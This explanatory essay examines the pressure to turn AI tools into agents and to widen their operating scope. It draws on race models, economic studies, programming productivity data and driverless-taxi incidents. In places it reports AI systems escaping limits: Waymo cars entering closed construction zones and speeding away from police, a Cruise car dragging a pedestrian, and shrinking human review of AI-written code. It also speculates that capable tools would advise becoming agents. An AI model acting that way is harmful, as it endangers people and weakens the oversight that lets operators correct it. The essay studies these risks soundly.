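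YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting which one a user would watch next. It replaced that system with one trained by reinforcement learning, which took account of the later effects of each recommendation. According to the lead researcher, this was the site's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new software still only recommended videos, but YouTube had made it more like an agent because that was better for business.

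*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the assumption that a highly capable AI would resemble a single mind with a goal. It proposes "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialized systems that together could do what a general intelligence could. Gwern summarizes Drexler as expecting narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency. Gwern also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued earlier that a modern economy has too many kinds of task for special-purpose software, that some tasks would change before developers had finished, and that software able to learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage.

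So far Bostrom has been more accurate about how developers build AI, since one language model can now translate a letter, write code and plan a holiday. Drexler may still be right about how companies should deploy it. An office could use the same model for payroll and for customer complaints, and give each service only the files and tools it needs. But the services stay separate only as long as the office keeps them that way. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* warns that people who know how to build an aligned AGI could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents, whether or not the aligned AGI was made out of tools.

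The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that people can have most of what they want from AI without building AGI. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports a speech in which he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" and recommended tool AI. Tegmark defines tools differently from Karnofsky, so a driverless taxi, which is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, can be a tool by Tegmark's. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), Tegmark distinguishes three powers (intelligence within a domain, generality and autonomy), and a controllable tool has only one or two of them. Unleash's *Tool AI* (2025), the summary of a talk, counts safe autonomous vehicles as tools. Similarly, Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* puts an auction-bidding bot among the least problematic kinds of AI, because it is autonomous but neither general nor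 especially capable.

The broader definition avoids Gwern's best argument. A driverless taxi takes its passengers where they want to go without anyone approving each turn. Tegmark asks people to give up only a single system that is autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. The AI companies are not giving it up. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the companies are trying to build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It adds that models trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents, whatever their makers intend.

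*Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan a very capable tool could offer for almost any goal would be to turn the tool into an agent, because the tool is one of its owner's most useful resources. This is speculative, and a tool might just as well suggest an ordinary plan. One reader asked the more practical question of how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time.

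### Competition and the race model

A company could know that its customers prefer agents and still refuse to sell them. Its restraint is unstable only if holding back also puts it behind its rivals and the fear of falling behind changes what it does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of pressure, but its model covers safety precautions in general and doesn't include the choice between tools and agents.

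In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the largest value of capability minus *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

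Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, the risk of disaster is now higher by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when:

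s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to face the extra risk it has taken. More enmity also lowers safety. A higher *μ* raises safety, because ability then matters more to the result and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

The results also depend on what the teams know about one another. With enmity at 0.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

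| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When *μ* is 1, extra rivals make a disaster more likely regardless of what the teams know. When *μ* is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams cut their precautions and a weak team rarely beats four others. If every team can see the others' capability, the leader cuts precautions when the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely with more teams. AI companies are probably closer to this last case, because they publish test results and release products.

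Real markets differ from the model in ways that should ease the pressure. In the model, teams race once for a prize only one can win, whereas several taxi companies can share a city. Customers can also leave after an accident, and regulators can step in before the next product. But a disaster in the model leaves the winning team with nothing, while a company whose agent deletes a client's records may pay for only part of the damage, so it could have more reason to cut precautions than any team in the model.

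Tegmark doubts that rivals would want to race. In a post that the Future of Life Institute (2024) reproduced, he calls AGI "so uncontrollable that China won't want it either". Fear of disaster doesn't stop the race in the model, since every team values a disaster at zero and many still take risks. But if nobody could control an AGI, as Tegmark claims, no team could succeed and none would have a reason to hurry. This would end the race only if the competitors believed it, and companies still trying to build AGI evidently don't.

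Karnofsky answered the race argument differently in 2012. He thought that anyone reckless enough to release an unsafe agent for the sake of power would also ignore research on how to make it safe, so he saw the remedy as security measures to stop people from launching such agents. Gwern accepts that laws, or the fear of rare disasters, may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but insists that "the pressure will always be there".

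### How the predictions have fared

Gwern was right that the market would favor agents over tools. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) credits Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the generative AI boom, but judges that Gwern's prediction was already proving more accurate, because people were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. As of late 2026, the leading AI companies all sell agents.

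Karnofsky's prediction that people would wait until they were very confident has proved largely wrong. Summer Yue, for example, trusted OpenClaw with her real inbox after it had behaved well on a small one. Many people have connected agents to their own accounts on similar evidence. Convenience was enough to persuade them, even without greed or competitive pressure.

The prediction that agents would be more intelligent has had mixed results. As Barak emphasized, language models gained very broad knowledge by predicting text. Gwern had expected networks designed by reinforcement learning to outperform those designed by people, but people designed the transformer, the type of network behind language models. However, reinforcement learning has since brought large gains in mathematics and programming, which fits Gwern's account. He also notes that GPT-3 could imitate agents although its makers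 had trained it only to predict text. The line between a tool and an agent has turned out to be less clear than Karnofsky's definition or Gwern's title suggests.

But tools have not disappeared. Many people still use language models only to answer questions, often the same models that act as agents elsewhere. People also remain involved in work where Gwern doubted their value. Airliners still carry pilots, although he thought it unclear whether they make flights safer overall. Waymo's cars can call on remote staff, and many software agents still ask permission before a risky step.

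Gwern's argument is hard to refute because he allows that laws and fear can keep a limit in place, so the argument fits whether a limit is removed or kept. He does not estimate how long a limit can be expected to last or how strong a law would have to be to preserve it. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular limit needs evidence about what has happened to similar ones.

### From tools to limits on scope

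Gwern argues mainly against systems that leave every action to a person. An agent with a narrow scope, such as a driverless taxi confined to one city, still acts on its own. A company can therefore keep its agents in a small area, or give them few tools, and still get most of the speed it would lose with tool AI.

The bottleneck returns when part of a job falls outside the agent's scope. Suppose an agent can read invoices and match them to orders, but a person has to make the payments. If payment takes a tenth of the total time, the figures are the same as in the approval example, and the faster the agent gets, the more the firm gains by letting it make the payments too. This pressure would not arise if the whole job were within the agent's scope. For instance, a firm might let the agent handle stationery orders from start to finish and give it no part in buying machinery.

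The argument about users also becomes weaker. A passenger travelling across town doesn't care whether the taxi could drive in another state. The limit matters to someone who needs to reach an airport outside the map, because that person can't use the service at all. The company sees this as lost sales, but the trips it does offer are as fast as before.

Learning could be a reason to widen a system's scope or to limit it. Gwern warns that a system trained on routine cases may fail badly outside them. That is a reason to be careful about widening the scope, but also a reason for the company to collect data beyond the current boundary. The company can collect this data before it offers the wider service to customers, by using a safety driver in the car or working on copies of real files.

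The part of the argument about competition applies to operating scope with the least change. If one taxi company opens service to the airport, its competitors lose those passengers even if their own cars are safer. Gwern expects agents to come under pressure to gain more agency, but he uses "agency" both for freedom from approval and for the range of things a system can do. Feng and colleagues separate the two, and the pressure on each comes from a different source. Requiring approval becomes more expensive as AI gets faster, whatever the job. The cost of limiting scope depends on how much paying work lies outside the limit, which may be very little for an assistant that answers questions about staff benefits and a great deal for a taxi company that serves only one city.

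## How much a wider scope is worth

When a company loosens a limit on a system's operating scope, it gains revenue from work the limit had ruled out and adds some risk of harm, but it rarely pays for all of that harm. The balance between the added revenue and the harm the company expects to pay for determines when it will want to widen the scope and how much it will resent being told not to.

### One company's decision

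Suppose a company can widen the scope of its system and earn extra revenue, *R*, after paying the running costs of the new service. The change also adds a probability, *p*, of an accident that does harm worth *L*. If the company would end up paying a share, *b*, of that harm, it gains on average by widening the scope whenever:

R > b × p × L

Suppose widening the scope brings in $100 million and adds a 2% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million. The company would bear 30% of that, or $60 million, so it expects to gain $40 million and widens the scope. Other people bear the remaining $140 million, so the company and everyone else together lose $100 million on average.

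The company in this example knows the true risk, so more testing would only confirm its choice. It would keep the limit if it had to bear more than half of the harm, or if the chance of an accident were above about 3.3%.

A company may bear only a small share of the harm its system causes. A company with $3 billion in assets can't pay for $10 billion of damage, whatever a court orders, which alone limits its share to 30%. Some victims may never learn which system harmed them. But customers may leave after a bad accident, and that can cost the company more than the damages.

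The example is also a little unfair to the company, because it counts only revenue as a benefit. Passengers may value a ride at more than the fare, and a taxi that crashes less often than the human drivers it replaces reduces total harm. If passengers gained more than $100 million beyond their fares, widening the scope would benefit society overall, even after counting the full expected cost.

Competition can make a wider scope worth more to a company without changing the risk. Suppose a rival is about to widen its own scope and will take $50 million of the company's existing sales unless the company does the same. Widening is then worth $150 million to the company, so it will go ahead unless it bears more than 75% of the harm.

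A wider scope may also be valuable for the data it produces. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a feedback loop in which agents generate training data as they work and use it to improve. A firm can copy each improvement to all its agents, so its costs may keep falling as it grows. They also expect that agents which carry skills from one field to another could lead firms into new industries. Their argument is theoretical and they don't measure the effect, but if it is right, a company might widen a system's scope at a loss to get the data.

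When accidents are rare, experience does little to correct a company's estimate of the risk. If a company makes ten changes like the one in the example, it has an 82% chance of getting through all ten without an accident. If the true risk were only 0.2% each time, the chance would be 98%. A clean record is likely in both cases, so the company can learn little from it about which risk it is running. At the risk in the example, the ten changes bring in $1 billion and create $2 billion of expected harm.

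### Why coverage pays more than proportionally

The extra revenue from a wider scope depends on how the new work combines with the old. A taxi company can serve a trip only if both ends lie in its service area. Suppose 60% of all trip ends in a city are inside the area, and where a trip starts doesn't affect where it finishes. The company can then serve 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of trips. If it expands until 80% of trip ends are inside, it can serve 64% of trips, which is 78% more than before, though the area includes only a third more trip ends.

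| Trip ends inside the area | Trips the company can serve | Gain from the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4 points |
| 40% | 16% | 12 points |
| 60% | 36% | 20 points |
| 80% | 64% | 28 points |
| 100% | 100% | 36 points |

Each expansion is worth more than the one before, because a new neighbourhood adds trips to every neighbourhood already covered. The last fifth of the city is worth nine times as much as the first. So a company that has just expanded has more reason to expand again, at least until it covers the whole city.

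In practice, trips cluster. People shop, eat and visit friends near home, so a small area can serve more trips than the table suggests. If a share *q* of trips start and end in the same neighbourhood, and the rest are independent as before, then with a share *c* of trip ends inside the area:

Trips served = q × c + (1 − q) × c²

When half of all trips are local, the company can serve 48% of trips at 60% coverage and 72% at 80%. Expanding coverage from 60% to 80% therefore adds 50% more trips instead of 78%. If every trip were local, revenue would rise in proportion to coverage.

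Clustering can also make one place unusually valuable. If an airport just outside the existing area accounts for 5% of trip ends, then 10% of all trips start or end there, because nobody takes a taxi from the airport to itself. If 90% of those trips have their other end inside the area, adding the airport adds 9% of the city's trips. Expanding ordinary coverage from 60% to 65% of trip ends would add only about 6%. Limits on roads also matter, because a ban on freeways can rule out a trip between two places inside the area.

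Rising returns make it hard to judge expansions one at a time. Suppose a company covers 40% of trip ends in a city, and serving all the city's trips would be worth $500 million to it. Each further step of 20 points adds $120 million of expected harm that the company would bear. The next three steps bring in $100 million, $140 million and $180 million, so the first loses $20 million but all three together gain $60 million. A company that plans ahead will therefore take the unprofitable first step, and a regulator who assesses only that step won't see that its purpose is to make the later ones possible.

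A similar calculation applies to software agents, and the share of jobs they can finish may rise even more steeply with scope. If a job has ten steps and the agent has permission for each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it can finish only 35% of jobs alone. At 95% it can finish 60%, and at 99% about 90%. Permissions tend to cluster too, because similar jobs use the same tools. An office worker can also usually complete the missing part after some delay, whereas no one can do this for a passenger whose taxi stops at the edge of its map.

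### An economy with and without agents

Some economists have tried to value a much larger change, in which AI may do any work at all. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) compared an imaginary Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an imaginary Agent World, where AI can replace people entirely and make more copies of itself. Sytsma chose these extremes to put bounds on the economic stakes in the dispute over tools and agents.

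The two economies produce output, *Y*, from capital, *K* (machines and buildings), technology, *A*, and labor. With *H* human workers and *N* AI agents, the production functions are:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

The symbol *ω* is the number of human workers one agent is worth, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. Total labor is the number of people plus *ω* times the number of agents. If a country has 100 million workers and each agent is worth one of them, adding 100 million agents doubles its labor and, with capital and technology unchanged, raises output by about 57%. Tool World has no term for agents, so its labor grows only as fast as its population.

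Sytsma calculates the number of agents by multiplying the stock of computing hardware by a conversion rate, which he varies a thousandfold because nobody knows how much computing a human-level agent will need. Each year the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on hardware, and the price of hardware falls by 15%. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the conversion rate starts to improve as hardware gets cheaper, which represents agents helping to build more agents. In the most favourable case, halving the price of hardware doubles the number of agents that each unit supports. A dollar also buys twice as much hardware, so it pays for four times as many agents.

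AI also speeds up technological progress. In Tool World, assistance makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents do research alone, and each is as productive as 1 to 20 human researchers. As in the past, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so it takes ever more research to keep technology growing at the same rate.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from their ranges. In the model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% with tools, and an average of 5.8% with agents.

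| Agent World compared with Tool World | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean gap in annual growth | 3.8 percentage points |
| Median gap in annual growth | 2.6 percentage points |
| Average size of the economy in 2045 | 3.6 times as large |
| Runs in which Tool World grows faster | about 2% |

A minority of extreme runs pull up the averages. A steady gap of 2.6 points would make Agent World about 1.7 times as large by 2045, which is a better guide to a typical run than 3.6 times. In the 2% of runs where tools do better, agents are inefficient and short of computing power, and the difference is only about a tenth of a point a year. The gap depends most on the conversion rate from hardware to agents, which is also one of the least certain numbers in the model.

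Growth barely improves in runs where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but where they make up at least 90%, Agent World is growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. Sytsma takes this as a sign that partial adoption captures only a fraction of the benefit. The evidence may be weaker than it looks, because agents were cheap and capable to begin with in most of the runs with the most agent researchers. A government might not get the same growth by raising agents' share from 50% to 90%.

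### The price of forgoing agents

Sytsma also calculates how large the safety benefits of Tool World would have to be to make up for its slower growth. Sytsma assumes a planner who must choose between the two worlds without knowing which of the 1,000 runs will come true. A more cautious planner gives less weight to the few runs with spectacular growth, and so needs a smaller safety benefit to accept Tool World. With future output discounted at 8% a year, the required benefit ranges from 1.2 times annual GDP for a very cautious planner to 2.8 times for one who hardly minds risk.

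These sums are large, but small compared with the cost of a catastrophe. If a disaster would cost 50 years of GDP, Tool World would be better once agents added between 2.4% and 5.6% to its probability. That conversion is rough and probably understates the case for caution, because a planner who dislikes risk would give extra weight to the disaster as well. Growth after 2045 weakens that case, because the required benefit rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP when Sytsma lets the gap continue.

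In the median run, allowing agents to start multiplying a year earlier is worth about 60% of annual GDP, or roughly 5% a month. At that rate, a two-year delay for safety work would cost as much as the cautious planner's whole threshold.

All these figures come from a model in which alignment is solved, so the agents never cause accidents, deceive anyone or need to be shut down. The 3.8 points a year is therefore the extra growth from agents that are both unrestricted and safe. A company that loosens the limits on a poorly aligned agent gets some of that growth along with harm that the model doesn't estimate. It would be a mistake to quote the 3.8 points as the growth lost by keeping today's limits. If alignment were solved, few people would want most of those limits.

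Neither Tool World nor Agent World contains the kind of system that companies usually restrict. A driverless taxi that may only work in one city is an agent, so it doesn't exist in Tool World. It doesn't exist in Agent World either, because agents there can take any job. The model gives the value of going from no agents to unlimited ones, but not how much of that value would come from adding one more city or software permission.

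Tool World may also understate the gains from tools, because its tools raise output only by speeding up research. If an AI assistant helps an accountant finish the books in half the time, that adds nothing directly to output in the model. Sytsma points out that the resulting gain of 0.2 points a year is close to a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu. But counting such direct gains would narrow the gap.

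The assumption that people and agents simply add together probably matters most. It means an economy with enough agents can keep growing even if no human does anything more. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would be much slower if agents needed people to work alongside them, and studies of programmers give some idea of how much agents need people.

### Measured gains in programming

Programmers adopted AI agents early, and their work leaves detailed records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues review before accepting it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January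 2024 to April 2026.

The company met its target in the tenth month, when active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. To find out how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to coworkers whose use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once and could have come from AI or something else.

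Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, but most of the gain came later, as the developer used it more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output over nine months, while light users gained nothing, although productive people may simply use AI more. Developers gained 44% in newer parts of the code. In parts from before 2022, they gained 12%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The company was keen to use AI tools and did not cap spending on them, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for other firms.

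More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, to avoid comparing AI users with people who were using AI unobserved. The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work under a developer's supervision; and agents that take a whole task and work alone. Together they had these effects:

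| Stage of production | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage between writing code and publishing software. Some of the extra lines may be padding, since AI tends to write longer code than people do, but the gain also shrinks at later stages, from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

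The study covers only public code, so it misses most of what companies write for themselves. Both groups of researchers stopped collecting data in spring 2026, and better models have come out since. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early users of one agent, Claude Code, jumped when a stronger model arrived, and they attribute most of the growth in gains over time to the models. By contrast, He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after new releases, but they could easily have missed one because so few of the company's developers still worked without AI. If Demirer and colleagues are right, today's gains are probably larger than either study measured.

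### Complements and substitutes

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a chain in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with fresh effort. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how well one can replace the other. It is zero if neither is any use without a matching amount of the other, as with cars and drivers, and infinite if either can fully replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, close to the car-and-driver case.

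Suppose AI multiplies the code reaching a stage by *A*, while human effort there stays the same. If *θ* is how strongly the stage's output responded to extra code at the outset, output is multiplied by:

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Take a stage that initially depends equally on code and human effort, so that *θ* is 0.5:

| Increase in code | Output if σ = 0.25 | Output if code fully replaces effort |
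|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 5.5 times |
| Unlimited | 1.26 times | Unlimited |

At the estimated elasticity, unlimited code raises output by only 26%, and most of that gain comes from the first doubling. Under full replacement, which Sytsma assumes for labor, output has no ceiling. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, since one covers steps in making software and the other covers workers in a whole economy. But AI has gone furthest in programming, and if people remain a bottleneck there, Sytsma's growth figures look too high for any period in which people still have to check and release the work.

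Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect such bottlenecks to determine how fast change happens throughout the economy. They think AI will transform society and its abilities will keep improving quickly, but people and organizations will change more slowly. Slow clinical trials are one of their examples. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading agents. That is a reason to doubt Sytsma's assumption that every AI researcher will be worth at least one human.

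When adoption is slow, the bottleneck makes it more valuable to give AI the next stage of the work, just as faster AI makes it more valuable to drop human approval. So slow adoption doesn't necessarily make limits on scope easier to keep, even if a company that can't yet use everything an agent produces loses little by restricting that agent. In the example above, doubling the human effort at a stage would originally have raised output by 21%. After AI has multiplied the code by ten, doubling that effort almost doubles output, whether the effort comes from more reviewers or from an agent with permission to review. Kapoor and colleagues treat bottlenecks as something to work on, and ask how to make drug testing faster.

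The software company with the doubling target went through this change. By April 2026 its developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer left a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

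He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, although that measure would miss faults that take a long time to appear. They advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. This company had counted only completed pull requests, so it could meet its goal while people read less and less of the code.

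## Driverless taxis: how their limits were widened and reimposed

Car companies began loosening limits on automated driving long before anyone sold AI agents, and American regulators have published much of the record. Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody at the wheel inside an approved area, started with high autonomy and a narrow scope. Tesla started with low autonomy and a wide scope, selling cars whose software steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads while the owner watches and takes over when necessary.

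Waymo and Tesla face commercial pressure to loosen different limits. Waymo earns nothing from a trip it can't serve, so it gains by adding places and roads. A Tesla owner can already use the software on most trips but has to keep watching it, so Tesla gains by reducing how much supervision the software needs. A supervised system is much easier to build than a driverless one. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had technology by 2013 that could drive on freeways under an employee's supervision. Waymo took another 12 years to offer driverless freeway rides to the public.

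### Tesla and the Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using the company's Autopilot software drove into the side of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had designed the steering feature for roads with controlled access, which have no crossing traffic, and said so in the owner's manual, but owners could still switch it on elsewhere. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

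The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, reported on the crash in September 2017. It recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to restrict automated control to the conditions they had designed it for. The car's software would then have enforced a limit that had been written in the manual. The board also asked for better ways to check that drivers were paying attention.

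Tesla didn't add the restriction. In March 2019, another Tesla driver using Autopilot died when the car hit a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla told investigators that an operational design domain doesn't apply to a system with a human supervisor, because the driver decides where to use it. The board disagreed and named Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to its intended conditions as a contributing cause. It also criticized the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for having no method of verifying that carmakers had such safeguards.

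Tesla's argument would be sound if drivers supervised reliably. A driver can watch the road without holding the wheel, so the 25 seconds at Williston don't prove inattention by themselves. But investigators found that the drivers in both crashes had relied too much on the software. When a system with a wide scope depends on a human supervisor, its safety is limited by how well that person supervises, and people have fewer reasons to stay alert when the software is good.

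In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled more than two million cars. The software update made warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver, including extra ones away from controlled-access highways. Owners could still use the feature there, although the board had asked six years earlier for a limit on where people could use the system. Four months after the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Tesla had already widened the scope of what it sold in November 2022, when it opened a test version of software that also drives on city streets to every North American customer who had paid for it.

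### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, chose the same design as Waymo and tried to grow quickly. General Motors had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. San Francisco officials were already unhappy with both companies at the start of 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the officials criticized them for trying to keep basic data about their driving confidential. Waymo replied that it rigorously reviewed its safety before each expansion.

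In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite the city's objections. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still struck her, then stopped. It misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers normally want a driverless car to pull out of traffic as a fallback, but here that caused some of the harm because the car hadn't detected that someone was underneath.

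The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, declaring the cars unsafe for public use and saying that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024. The revenue target is good evidence that Cruise had a motive to expand, but it doesn't show that haste caused the crash. Such a crash would have been less likely with fewer cars, but each car would still have had the faulty fallback.

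### What freeways were worth to Waymo

Until November 2025, Waymo did not carry paying passengers on highways. A Lawfare writer described the effect on a 30-mile trip from San Francisco to Palo Alto. An Uber would have cost $100.81 and taken just over an hour, while Waymo quoted $109.47 and two and a half hours. Few people would repeatedly choose the slower, more expensive ride, so Waymo was losing most long trips, even those that began and ended inside its service area.

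When Waymo began driverless freeway trips for employees in Phoenix, well before it offered them to the public, it said that freeways would be "especially important as we scale our operations to other cities" (Waymo, 2024). It said that a trip from the city's main airport to northern Scottsdale, for example, could be 50% faster by freeway.

Waymo began offering public freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area on 12 November 2025. *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* also announced that Waymo's service would cover the whole peninsula from San Francisco to San Jose, with pickups at San Jose's airport. According to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*, the Bay Area service covered more than 260 square miles, and only selected riders could take freeway trips at first. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that freeway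 travel cut Bay Area ride times by as much as 50%. Adding the airport and freeways together was probably worth more than adding either alone, since each new place adds possible trips to and from all the others.

Nine days later, the DMV approved the larger domain described earlier. Freeways must already have been within Waymo's permitted conditions, because the rides had started. The limit Waymo relaxed that month was therefore its own. By the following November, Waymo had also started freeway rides in Miami and Austin, bringing the total to five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

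Before the launch, Waymo had carried employees and guests on freeways for more than a year and driven millions of freeway miles in testing. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) quotes the journalist Andrew Hawkins explaining that the industry expected freeways to be the easy part because they have no jaywalkers and no left turns across oncoming traffic. But mistakes are more serious at high speed. A car at 65 miles an hour needs nearly seven times the braking distance of one at 25, and stopping in a traffic lane, which may be acceptable on a quiet street, is dangerous on a freeway.

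### A flood and two sets of road works

Waymo's first major change of operating scope in 2026 followed bad weather. On 20 April an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to the company's account to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on.

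Waymo narrowed its operating scope the same day, changing its cars' maps and weather rules to keep them off faster roads where and when flooding was more likely. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. In the United States, a recall can be a software update that doesn't require owners to return their vehicles. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, more than two weeks after it set the new limits, it was still developing a permanent fix.

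Waymo could act this fast partly because it owns every car. It had no private owners to notify, and nobody had bought a car expecting it to drive in heavy rain. Tesla can also change its software remotely, but a tighter limit would take away something its customers had paid for.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' ability to recognise closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars on Bay Area freeways drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way, so Waymo had either lifted the restriction by then or never applied it there.

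That spring, a passenger posted a video and an account of a freeway ride. According to the rider, the car swerved around large trucks, entered a closed road and sped away from police. The Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* quotes the rider as fearing death. A remote operator reportedly stepped in.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and paused freeway rides nationwide. Its filing lists two possible causes for the cars' behaviour. They either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second would be a fault in priorities, since a car might detect the cones and still cross them to avoid a truck. Even an excellent map of planned road works wouldn't correct that fault, although it would keep the car away from some of the places where it matters.

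The recall, which Waymo's safety board approved on 8 June, covered the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The remedy included new software that recognized construction zones better, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures so that it could route cars around them, and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

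Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and had updated every affected car by 29 June. According to the amended filing with NHTSA, Waymo started to resume freeway operations on 25 June, 37 days after the second restriction. Press reports date the return of passengers to late July. Both dates could be right if Waymo drove the freeways without paying passengers for the first month.

### The return and California's order

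*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes a gradual return, but other problems had come up in the meantime. On 8 July NHTSA's administrator wrote to the companies about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that the regulator wanted a solution by the end of July and that the deadline passed without one.

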